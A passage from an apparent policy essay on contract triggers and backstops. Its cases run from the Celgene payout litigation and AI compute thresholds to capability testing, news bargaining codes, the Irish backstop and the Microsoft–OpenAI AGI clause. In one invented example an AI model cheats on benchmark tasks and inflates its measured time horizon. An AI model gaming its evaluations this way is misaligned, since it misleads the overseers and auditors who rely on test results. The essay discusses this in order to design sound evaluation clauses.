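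UMB Bank, as trustee for the holders, sued in June 2021. It claimed that Bristol-Myers had left necessary information out of its first application and had not made the factories ready for inspection. The parties then spent years arguing about whether UMB could bring the case. The agreement allowed registered holders to replace the trustee, but the investors who voted for UMB held their rights through a nominee, Cede & Co., which was the registered holder of nearly all the rights. A federal judge dismissed the suit on this ground in September 2024.

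UMB filed a second suit, and in December 2025 the same judge let it go ahead, including a claim that Bristol-Myers breached its duty of good faith by delisting the rights from the stock exchange, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports. UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* page lists a May 2026 opinion in which he refused to reconsider. That month he also ruled that a former Celgene shareholder could not enforce the agreement on his own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026).

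Then, in August, the Second Circuit's *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) revived the first suit. The appeals court held that Bristol-Myers had accepted UMB as trustee at the time and could not object now. By October 2026, almost six years after the deadline, no court had decided whether the company's efforts were diligent.

The problem started with the deadline. The right was supposed to pay Celgene's shareholders more if the drugs turned out well, but a 36-day delay is almost no evidence of whether a cancer therapy is good. If the payment had shrunk evenly over the 180 days after the deadline instead of falling to zero at once, the holders would have received $7.20 per right. Bristol-Myers would still have been tempted to delay, but much less so, because each day would have saved it only about $36 million.

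Lawyers have tried several other ways to protect such triggers. Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026), a law firm's drafting guide, covers the 19 such agreements in 116 large acquisitions of listed drug companies since 2015. Most of these agreements pay separately for each milestone. The guide suggests extending deadlines for delays beyond the company's control, such as a government shutdown. It also describes the regulator's acceptance of an application as harder to manipulate than its approval. That is debatable, since a company can be slow to file, but an investigator would have fewer steps to examine.

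According to the guide, sellers benefit most from a sentence that forbids the buyer to consider the payment itself when deciding how hard to try. Ten of the 19 agreements contain one. The Celgene definition of diligent efforts has no such sentence, so Bristol-Myers could argue that a drug was less profitable because it would cost the company an extra $6.4 billion.

The guide also reports a case in which the drafters described the procedure too narrowly. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis* (2026), the parties tied a payment to clearance of a medical device through one FDA route, known as 510(k). The Supreme Court of Delaware held that the sellers bore the risk that the device would have to take another route, and refused to read an alternative into the contract. Gibson Dunn advises sellers to include any successor or alternative route that gives a similar result. When parties name a procedure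 in the text, they should also decide what will replace it.

### Training compute

Governments that regulate advanced AI need a trigger that works before anyone knows what a new model can do. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

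A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the EU threshold. An inspector with access to the data centre could check this against the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵.

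Compute is therefore known early and is fairly easy to verify. A developer can't reduce it much without giving something up, but may dispute what counts, for instance when one model generates the training data for another. Its weakness is that the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the eight-month rate held for four years, six halvings would let a developer match a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations with about 1.6 × 10²³. Even at fourteen months, the developer would need less than a tenth of the original amount. Developers can also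 make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As developers spend more on training, ordinary models pass 10²⁵ while the most advanced ones move further ahead. The threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer among the most advanced, while still missing a small, efficient model that is dangerous.

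The Act allows for some of this. Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. These provisions back the threshold with a vague standard, which makes the law more accurate but also leads to more argument. The threshold is still useful because it determines whether the developer or the Commission has to start that argument.

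Anthropic once tried to correct for better training methods directly. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, required the company to reassess a model comprehensively after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for more efficient methods. If a new model used twice as many operations as the last one, and a better method made each operation twice as effective, effective compute would have risen fourfold.

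Effective compute is closer to what matters than raw compute, but it is harder for outsiders to check. An inspector could confirm the doubling of operations from the hardware records. To confirm the doubling in efficiency, they would need Anthropic's own research on how its methods compared, and they might also have to agree with the company on which tasks to use for the comparison. The six-month limit is much cruder, but anyone can check whether six months have passed. It also covered improvements in tools and fine-tuning, which the company had no good way to measure.

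Neither part of Anthropic's trigger established that a model was dangerous. Neither needed to, because the trigger led only to another assessment, and a false alarm would waste some researchers' time. A drafter can accept a crude trigger for starting a more careful examination, but should be wary of using one to shut down a company.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A more careful examination has to measure what the model can do. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, written when companies had only just begun to publish policies of this type, calls promises based on such measurements "if-then commitments". If a model has a specified capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. A capability trigger fits the purpose of the duty far better than a compute trigger does. It also lets people who disagree about when dangerous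 AI will arrive sign the same commitment, since those who think it is far off will expect to pay for little more than testing.

The primer's example is a model that could advise someone on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The primer defines this capability quite precisely. The model would have to give someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

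Nobody can test that directly. The ideal experiment would give the model to half of a group of such people and compare how many in each half produced a weapon. Researchers could instead have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, though such studies are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model, record where the volunteers needed help, and use those records to write questions for real models.

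The simplest test to run, and the most common one when the primer appeared, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than helping someone make a weapon, so a model that fails probably can't do that. A model that passes may or may not be able to, so the test becomes less useful as models improve and more of them pass.

Test results can understate a model's capability if the testers gave it poor instructions or withheld tools that a determined user would have, and can overstate it if the model memorised similar questions during training. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that experienced testers try hard to get the best performance out of the model, and that safeguards become due when the results show the model is close to having the capability. This buffer gives developers time to act, but it also means that some will have to adopt safeguards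 before they need them.

This kind of trigger doesn't suit some dangers. The primer mentions risks that build up through many small incidents, where no single test result shows when to act. For these risks, a developer would do better to watch for the incidents and respond to them.

Financial results are easier to audit than any of this, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied their definition of AGI to $100 billion in profits. But high profits don't show that a model is dangerous, because a harmless model can also make a company rich.

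### Two models, five results

Whether a model meets the trigger can depend on how testers run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and testers connect a model to it through software called a harness. In an invented example, Model A scores 60% on a standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 95% on a second harness with features that the model's developer designed to help it manage what it remembers.

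Another common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose testers estimate it for Model B, from the same developer, and catch the model cheating on some tasks. They get 10 hours if they count those attempts as failures, 60 hours if they leave them out, and 200 hours if they count them as successes.

The developer has signed the following clause:

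> The Developer shall develop its models responsibly. In any event, it shall not release a model that scores 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3, or has a time horizon of 12 hours or more, until an independent auditor has approved its safeguards.

The invented results would both trigger the clause and not trigger it, even though its two numbers and respected benchmark make it look precise.

| Model | Result | How the testers obtained it | Trigger met? |
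|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | Standard harness | No |
| Model A | 95% | Harness with the developer's memory features | Yes |
| Model B | 10 hours | Cheating counts as failure | No |
| Model B | 60 hours | Attempts with cheating left out | Yes |
| Model B | 200 hours | Cheating counts as success | Yes |

If the developer wanted to release Model A, it would cite 60%, and its critics would cite 95%. Both sides would be honest, so even with a benchmark the parties would again be arguing over what "responsibly" means.

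To repair the clause, the parties have to decide what the test should measure. The standard harness lets them compare companies fairly. But the clause is about safeguards before release, so it is better to test what users could do with the model. That means letting the model use every tool that users will have, and treating the higher score as the relevant one.

Cheating is harder to score. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring hasn't shown that it could have done the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the parties should count the attempt as a success, because under this clause a false alarm leads to an audit, while a missed warning could put a dangerous model on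 the market.

A repaired clause might read:

> The Developer shall develop its models responsibly. Without limiting that duty, it shall in any event obtain an independent auditor's approval of a model's safeguards before releasing the model if, in the Tester's tests, the model
>
> (a) scores 80% or more on the version of ARC-AGI-3 identified in Annex A, on either of the two harnesses listed there; or
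>
> (b) has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours or more on the tasks listed in Annex A. If the model cheats in an attempt, the Tester shall correct the flaw that allowed it and repeat the attempt. If the Tester cannot correct the flaw, the attempt counts as a success.
>
> At least 60 days before release, the Developer shall give the Tester the final model and every tool it intends to offer with it. If the Tester has no valid result after 60 days, the model counts as having met the condition.

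Model A would now trigger the clause with its score of 95%. Model B would also trigger it if the Tester could not correct any of the flaws, because every attempt that involved cheating would then count as a success and the result would be 200 hours. The annex would also have to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget for each and the method for calculating the time horizon, since any of these can change the result.

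The 60-day period ensures that the warning comes before release. Under the last sentence, a developer gains nothing by handing over an incomplete model. That sentence also covers the case where the benchmark stops working because every new model gets nearly everything right. It could also penalise a developer for a slow or careless tester, so the developer will want a say in choosing the tester. The parties should keep the 12-hour threshold well within the range of the listed tasks, because a set of short tasks can't show whether a model could manage much longer ones.

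The repair does little to serve the duty's purpose. A high score on puzzles or long software tasks suggests that a model is generally capable, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon. The clause uses these scores only to require an audit, and they may be good enough for that. To ban a model outright, the parties would need a test more like the laboratory study with volunteers, and they would have to pay for it before they knew whether it was necessary.

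## Setting the consequence

Many backstops have harsher consequences than an audit. They end an exclusive licence, send a dispute to an arbitrator or keep a country inside another's customs rules. These consequences matter even if they never occur, because people consider what they will get if the talks fail when they negotiate. Economists call that outcome the disagreement point.

### How the consequence changes a deal

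Suppose the inventor and the manufacturer have promised to negotiate in good faith over a licence for her next lamp, which would earn them $100,000 a year between them. If the talks fail, the manufacturer can make $40,000 a year by using its factory for something else, and the inventor gets nothing. A deal would therefore create a surplus of $60,000. In the simplest version of a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. If the deal is worth *S* and the two sides would get *d₁* and *d₂* without it, the first side receives

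*d₁* + (*S* − *d₁* − *d₂*)/2.

The inventor can expect $30,000 and the manufacturer $70,000.

With a backstop, an arbitrator writes the licence after ninety days without agreement. Both sides expect that arbitration, after fees and delay, would leave the inventor with $45,000 and the manufacturer with $35,000. The surplus from settling is now $20,000, and the inventor gets $55,000 under the formula. That is $25,000 a year more than she would get without the backstop, and the parties never need to hire the arbitrator.

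| Backstop | Inventor, if talks fail | Manufacturer, if talks fail | Surplus from a deal | Inventor's share of a deal | Manufacturer's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Arbitration | $45,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| Arbitration that favours the inventor | $60,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| Arbitration that costs each side $30,000 more | $15,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |

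In the third row the inventor gains only $2,500 from a deal. If her lawyer would charge $3,000 for further talks, she is better off waiting out the ninety days. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If she expects $66,000 from the arbitrator while the manufacturer still expects $35,000, their expectations add up to more than the lamp will earn, so no deal can satisfy both.

The terms in the last row give each side $40,000 to lose if the talks fail, while keeping the same split as ordinary arbitration. But both sides would lose that money even if they negotiated in good faith and still couldn't agree. Real negotiators also don't always split a surplus evenly, since the more patient side tends to get more, but improving one side's disagreement point will usually improve its deal.

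### How large a penalty must be

If the aim is to deter a breach, the parties need to choose the size of a penalty. Suppose a deal is worth *V* to a party that complies, and the party could gain a further *G* by breaching it. The decider catches a real breach with probability *p*. With probability *q*, it wrongly finds that a compliant party has breached. In both cases the party pays a penalty *B*. On average it can expect

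- *V* − *qB* if it complies, and
- *V* + *G* − *pB* if it breaches.

Complying is at least as good as breaching if (*p* − *q*)*B* is at least *G*. Below that level the penalty is only a price, and the party will breach and pay it. There is also an upper limit, because a party that intends to comply won't sign if it expects mistaken penalties to cost more than the deal is worth. That requires *qB* to be no more than *V*. Together, the two conditions give

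*G*/(*p* − *q*) ≤ *B* ≤ *V*/*q*.

Let *G* be $2 million and *V* be $1 million. If the decider catches 80% of breaches and wrongly penalises 5% of compliant parties, any penalty between about $2.67 million and $20 million will work. That leaves plenty of room for error in choosing the penalty.

If the decider catches only 50% of breaches and wrongly penalises 30% of compliant parties, no penalty can both deter a breach and persuade an honest party to sign. Deterrence requires at least $10 million, but an honest party would accept at most $3.33 million. At $3 million, it would sign but gain more by breaching than by complying. At $10 million, it would expect to lose $3 million to wrongful penalties on a deal worth $1 million.

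A workable penalty exists only if *p*/*q* is at least 1 + *G*/*V*. In this example, the decider must be at least three times as likely to penalise a party that breached as one that complied. *B* does not appear in this condition, so a larger penalty can't compensate for a noisy trigger.

Better evidence can make a penalty workable. If the decider still catches half of all breaches but halves its false alarm rate to 15%, a penalty between $5.7 million and $6.7 million works. If the false alarm rate stays at 30%, the decider would have to catch 90% of breaches for any penalty to work, and at that rate only a penalty of exactly $3.33 million would. Reducing false alarms is probably easier in this example.

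A second examination also helps. Suppose the noisy trigger leads only to an audit, and the auditor confirms 90% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms. The chance of a penalty falls to 45% for a party that breached and 3% for one that complied, and any penalty from about $4.8 million to $33 million will work. This assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent of the trigger's, since an auditor who relied on the same faulty test would add little.

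Negotiators can tell that a trigger will often penalise the innocent even if, as Thomas objects, nobody can calculate exact figures before signing. They should also consider who receives the penalty. If it goes to the other party, that party gains from alleging breaches that never happened, and *q* may rise.

Courts also limit how large the consequence can be. American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual harm. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that a payment for breach must not be out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. In the same judgment, it upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost almost nothing. The English rule covers only consequences of a breach, so a licensor can probably avoid it by making exclusivity depend on royalties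 reaching a set level.

### Imposed terms

When parties fail to agree, an arbitrator can supply the missing terms. If the arbitrator may choose any figure and the parties expect a compromise, each has reason to start with an extreme one. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for players' salaries since 1974, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

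Suppose a newspaper wants a search company to pay for its articles, and the arbitrator privately considers $10 million fair. If the newspaper asks for $20 million and the company offers $7 million, the arbitrator picks the company's figure because it is closer. The newspaper would have won with $12 million. Each side therefore has reason to be moderate, and once their offers are close they may as well settle.

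Australia backed a duty to bargain with this kind of arbitration in 2021. The ACCC, its competition regulator, had first worked with the platforms and the news industry on voluntary codes, but thought the two sides were unlikely to agree on payment. Under the *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), the Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then negotiate in good faith with any registered news business that asks to bargain. If negotiation and mediation fail, a panel chooses between the two sides' final offers on payment. The panel can't order a publisher to pay the platform, so the lowest possible award is zero.

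No Treasurer had designated a platform by mid-2026, according to *News media bargaining code*, a page by the media regulator, ACMA. The duty to bargain has therefore never applied to any platform, and no panel has met. But Google and Meta signed more than 30 deals with news businesses. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the code's first year, judged that the two companies were highly unlikely to have done so without the law.

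The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The companies kept the contracts confidential, so the reviewers could not see what the platforms had paid. The reviewers relied partly on publishers such as Nine Entertainment, which had received money and so had a strong incentive to praise the law. Still, the voluntary talks had made little progress, and the deals came once arbitration became a real threat.

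Some publishers failed to get deals with one or both platforms. Google reached deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news, but both told the review that Meta had refused to negotiate and had given no reason. An association of commercial radio stations said that 90% of its networks had failed to get a deal with Google and 95% with Meta. Publishers could not call in an arbitrator unless the Treasurer had designated the platform, and the Treasurer had to consider how much the platform had already contributed to Australian news through its other deals. Once a platform had signed enough deals to be fairly safe from designation, the remaining publishers had little more bargaining power than before the law.

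The platforms could also escape by carrying no news. The Act forbids a designated platform to treat news businesses differently because some are registered or paid, so it could not remove only those that demanded money, but it could remove all of them. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, shortly before parliament passed the law, and Meta began to block it in Canada in 2023 over a similar law. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. *Google changes deal with small Australian publishers* (Muscat, 2025) puts Google's and Meta's original deals at more than A$200 million a year combined.

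Parliament responded in August 2026 with a charge called the News Bargaining Incentive. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* says it closes the loophole of avoiding payment by withdrawing news. *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, explains the rules. A group of companies with a large social media or search service and more than A$250 million in Australian digital advertising revenue owes 2.75% of that revenue. It can reduce the charge by paying at least eight news groups. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one cancels A$2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge, according to The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. The Australian Taxation Office's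 *News bargaining incentive* says the charge started on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

A platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe A$27.5 million. It could cancel the whole charge by paying large publishers about A$18.3 million, or small ones A$13.75 million. This gives the platform a clear reason to make deals, but the government also changed what publishers receive without a deal. It will distribute the charge to news businesses, most of it according to how many journalists they employ. As a group, publishers would therefore receive A$27.5 million if the platform signed no deals, and considerably less if it signed enough to cancel the charge.

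An individual publisher has different incentives. Suppose it employs 30% of the eligible journalists and can still claim its share of the fund if it has a deal. If the platform pays it A$4 million, the charge falls by A$6 million. Because 90% of the fund is distributed by number of journalists, the publisher's share falls by about A$1.6 million, leaving it with a net gain of A$2.4 million. The platform saves A$2 million. Other news businesses lose A$4.4 million, which funds both gains. Each publisher is therefore tempted to sign, even though publishers as a group would do better if they all refused.

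Publishers had little time to work this out, because nobody outside government saw the bill that divides the money until the month it passed (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026).

The first results are not encouraging. In November 2026 Google gave notice that it would end an agreement worth about A$3 million a year with an alliance of about two dozen small publishers, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz*, a German news report. Google blamed the new charge, saying it gave no incentive to make commercial deals, and planned no new ones. This is puzzling, because A$3 million paid to small publishers should cancel A$6 million of the charge. Google's agreements with more than 90 news businesses may already be enough to cancel what it owes. It may also prefer paying a tax to accepting that it should pay for news, especially if other governments are watching.

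Advertising revenue could also escape the charge by moving from search engines to chatbots, because the law doesn't count services that rely mainly on large language models as search services.

### First contracts in Canada

In much of Canada, labour law lets the parties call in an arbitrator without waiting for a minister to choose a target. When workers form a union, their employer must bargain with it in good faith. The first contract is the hardest to get, and an employer that opposes the union may still hope to drag out the talks until support for the union collapses.

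American labour law offers little remedy for bad-faith bargaining. In *H.K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), a company had refused for more than eight years to deduct union dues from wages, and the labour board found that it had bargained in bad faith. The Supreme Court held that the board could order the company to keep bargaining but could not order it to accept any particular contract term.

In 1973, British Columbia allowed arbitrators to write first contracts, and most other Canadian jurisdictions later did the same. An imposed contract usually lasts a year or two, after which the parties must negotiate the next one themselves. Some of these laws require the applicant to show that the other side bargained unreasonably, so the parties must again argue about good faith, which a backstop should avoid. Manitoba's law instead lets either side apply once a set period has passed.

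*First Contract Arbitration* (Susan Johnson, 2010) compares strikes and lockouts in Canadian jurisdictions with and without these laws, and estimates that the laws reduced the rate of stoppages in first negotiations by about half or more. Arbitrators have imposed few contracts, so most of this effect probably came from parties who settled because they knew an arbitrator was available.

This is stronger evidence than Australia's, because provinces adopted the laws at different times and Johnson could compare them. But a province that passes such a law may also help unions in other ways, and her comparison can't fully separate those effects from the law's. Her estimates also concern stoppages, which can fall even if the contracts are poor. An employer that still wants to get rid of the union can wait for the imposed contract to expire.

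Critics of compulsory arbitration worry that negotiators will stop making concessions and leave the arbitrator to set the terms, as the inventor might in the third row of the table. First-contract arbitration limits this danger because the parties can use it only once, though a union that expects more from an arbitrator than from a strike may still hold out when negotiating its first contract.

### Default rules

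A default rule, unlike an arbitrator's terms, is written before talks begin. The US Congress used default rules in 1984 to put pressure on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set. If it missed one, environmental groups could sue, but a court would usually just set another date. Companies could meanwhile carry on as before, so those that disliked a coming rule had reason to welcome the delay.

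In its 1984 amendments to the hazardous-waste law, Congress told the EPA to set standards for treating waste before companies buried it. The deadlines were staggered by group of waste, from November 1986 to May 1990. If the agency missed the first deadline, for solvents and dioxins, the law itself would ban companies from burying them. The default for wastes due in 1988 and 1989 was milder: companies could keep using landfills that met certain technical requirements if they certified that no practical treatment was available. In May 1990 a complete ban would take effect for every listed waste that still had no standard. Lawyers called these defaults "hammers", and the milder one the "soft hammer".

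The hammers reversed the effect of delay. A chemical company that had once hoped for a late rule now had to fear a ban, and it had good reason to help the EPA finish on time. The agency issued its standards for solvents and dioxins in time, and completed the last group in May 1990. It left many of the wastes due in 1988 to the soft hammer, which suggests that the milder default put less pressure on everyone. (The agency may also simply have postponed the hardest cases.)

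An agency in a hurry can meet a hammer deadline with a weak rule unless someone can challenge the rule's content. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected parts of the 1990 standards, including provisions that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them.

The EU used a looser default in its AI Act. A code of practice spells out the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts, overseen by the Commission's AI Office, drafted it with companies and other groups. Article 56(9) required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the drafters could not finish it by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

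The date was easy to check, but adequacy was a matter of judgment. Article 56(9) also said only that the Commission "may" act, and nobody had written the common rules. A chemical company in 1984 could read exactly what would happen if the EPA was late, whereas an AI developer had to guess whether the Commission would impose rules and whether they would be stricter than the draft code. A developer that expected strict rules had reason to help finish the code, but one that expected the Commission to hesitate could gain by stalling.

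The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the first deadline and about three weeks before the second. Missing the August date had a consequence and missing the May date did not, but the backstop may not explain the timing. The Act's duties for these developers also began to apply on 2 August, and companies wanted guidance by then whether or not the Commission was ready to step in.

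Article 56(9) also set no consequence for a company that refused to sign a finished code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta did not. Meta still had to comply with the Act, and under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The backstop covered the failure of the code as a whole, much as designation in Australia covered a platform's general conduct and did little for SBS.

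### The Irish backstop

A standing arrangement can last for years, so its terms have to be tolerable even if no deal ever replaces it. The best-known example is the backstop in the withdrawal agreement that British and EU negotiators completed in November 2018. Both sides wanted to avoid customs posts on the border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, but they had not yet negotiated their future trade relationship. The agreement required them to use their "best endeavours" to conclude, by the end of 2020, a deal that would replace the backstop.

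If the two sides had no such deal when the transition period ended, the whole United Kingdom would remain in a single customs territory with the EU, and Northern Ireland would also follow many EU rules on goods. These arrangements would continue until both agreed that some or all of them were no longer necessary.

Geoffrey Cox, the Attorney General, advised the British government on 13 November that the backstop would last indefinitely unless another agreement replaced it. He said the UK had no right to leave it on its own, even if talks had clearly broken down, and warned of "protracted and repeating rounds of negotiations". Ministers published the advice three weeks later, after the House of Commons found them in contempt of parliament for withholding it.

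The promise of best endeavours gave the UK only limited protection. If the EU refused to negotiate seriously, the UK could take it to arbitration and might eventually suspend some of its own obligations. But the EU could negotiate seriously and still reject every British proposal for honest reasons. In March 2019, after the EU had given further assurances, Cox thought the risk of the UK being trapped by EU bad faith was smaller, but he wrote that the legal risk "remains unchanged" if the talks failed because of genuine differences.

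The penalty inequality helps explain why this was so hard to accept. The backstop would take effect if there was no deal by a certain date, which could happen even if both sides had negotiated in good faith, so *q* was high. A party can accept such a trigger if the consequence is mild or temporary, but the backstop could bind the UK permanently. The House of Commons rejected the agreement in January 2019 by 230 votes, and twice more in March.

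The two sides also disagreed about whom the backstop favoured. British critics said it would give the EU no reason to offer a better deal, because the UK would follow EU customs rules without a vote on them. Some EU governments worried instead that the UK would have tariff-free trade without paying into the EU budget or accepting free movement of workers. Theresa May's government argued that the arrangement was uncomfortable enough for both sides to keep them negotiating. The US Congress had relied on a similar idea in 2011, when it set up automatic budget cuts that both parties disliked. In the Nash model, equal discomfort would leave the split unchanged and give both sides more to gain from a deal. But nobody could measure the discomfort in advance, and many members of parliament thought their own side would feel most of it.

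A time limit or a right to leave the backstop would have satisfied many critics. But the backstop was also Ireland's insurance against a hard border, which could have returned the day a time limit expired. No single exit clause could both give the UK a way out and give Ireland a guarantee that didn't depend on British consent.

In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government and the EU replaced the backstop with a separate arrangement for Northern Ireland, which would apply as soon as the transition period ended, whatever trade deal the two sides reached. The Northern Ireland Assembly votes regularly on whether to keep the arrangement's main trade provisions, and in December 2024 it voted to keep them.

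## Who decides that the trigger has been met

Most triggers need a person or body to decide whether they have been met. The Irish backstop was an exception because it would have started on a fixed date. The decider's chances of catching a real breach (*p* in the penalty calculation) and of penalising an innocent party (*q*) depend on what it can observe and what it stands to gain.

### Five possible deciders

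The parties to the lamp licence could choose any of five ways to decide whether the trigger has been met. The manufacturer could report its own shortfall, or the inventor could declare one after reading the royalty statement. The parties could leave the question to a court or arbitrator, or appoint an accountant to settle it. Or the licence could become non-exclusive automatically if the inventor's bank had not received $50,000 by 31 January.

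| Decider | Speed | Cost | Information | Bias | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Immediate | Very low | The best | Towards its own release | Never finds itself in breach |
| Promisee | Days | Very low | What the promisor reports | Towards collecting | Alleges a breach that didn't happen, or stays silent about a real one |
| Court or arbitrator | Months to years | High | What the parties can prove | Usually little | Rules too late to help |
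| Expert panel | Weeks to months | Moderate | Technical skill, but often the promisor's data | Depends on who appoints and pays | Has to invent the test it applies |
| Automatic process | A fixed date | Low after drafting | One fact | None on the day | Takes effect against a party that kept its promise |

A promisee has good reason to look for a breach, but it may also have reason to ignore one if it depends on the other party, as a small supplier depends on its only large customer. Courts have less at stake, but they are slow even when the facts are simple. In the Celgene case, everyone agreed on the date of the approval, but the judges still spent years on the question of who could sue.

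Buyers and sellers of companies often let an accountant settle disputes over the final accounts. This works because the accountant applies established rules to a narrow question. There are no such rules for judging whether a company negotiated in good faith, or whether a computer is as capable as a person, so a panel asked to judge either will partly be deciding what the question means. The panel may also depend on the promisor for evidence. The trusts, auditors and evaluators at AI companies face the same problem.

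When the process is automatic, the drafters decide in advance what will trigger it. Under the 1984 waste law, a landfill ban took effect without anyone having to find that the EPA had been slow. But an automatic process treats a manufacturer that neglected the lamp the same as one whose bank mislaid the transfer.

### What happens during a dispute

Drafters deciding who will sit on a tribunal can easily overlook the period before it rules. Suppose exclusivity is worth $5,000 a month to the manufacturer, and an arbitration would take a year and cost it $20,000. If the licence stays exclusive until the arbitrator decides, the manufacturer gains $40,000 by disputing a shortfall it knows is real. If the licence becomes non-exclusive as soon as the inventor sends a notice, a manufacturer that knows the shortfall is real will give up the dispute. But an honest manufacturer would lose $60,000 while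 it waited to prove the inventor wrong, and she might license a competitor in the meantime.

A faster decision makes either default less harmful. Since 1998, either party to most British construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser must comply at once but can reopen the question in court later. In the lamp licence, 28 days of undeserved exclusivity would be worth less than $5,000, barely enough to pay a lawyer. If the dispute is only about money, the parties can also put the disputed sum in an account that neither controls.

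When the evidence is inconclusive, the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability. The developer can release the model if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but has to wait if the developer must show that it is safe.

The parties can choose the burden by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *r* be the probability that the trigger has occurred, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Applying the consequence does less expected harm if *rM* is greater than (1 − *r*)*F*, or

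*r* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the consequence only moves money from one company to another, wrongly finding that the trigger has been met is about as bad as wrongly finding that it hasn't, so the threshold is a 50% probability. If missing a dangerous model would be four times as bad as delaying a safe one, the threshold is 20%, and a panel that sees a 40% chance of danger should stop the release. The repaired benchmark clause followed the same logic in treating a missing test result as a positive one.

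### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies published some of the terms, but others are known only from press reports about undisclosed documents or from evidence in a lawsuit.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that point. OpenAI's website later said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover such a system (Fortune, 2024). The contract stayed private until Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to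 trial in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract used almost the same definition as the Charter.

Keeping AGI out of a commercial licence suited a non-profit whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. But it meant that OpenAI's board could end OpenAI's obligations to its largest investor by deciding that a vaguely defined event had occurred. OpenAI would gain by finding that it had built AGI, whereas under its Charter promise to assist a rival, it would gain by finding that nobody else was close.

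It was hard to measure whether a system met the definition, so the definition could not restrain the board much, especially if legal or ethical concerns slowed the system's use, as The Daily Star suggests.

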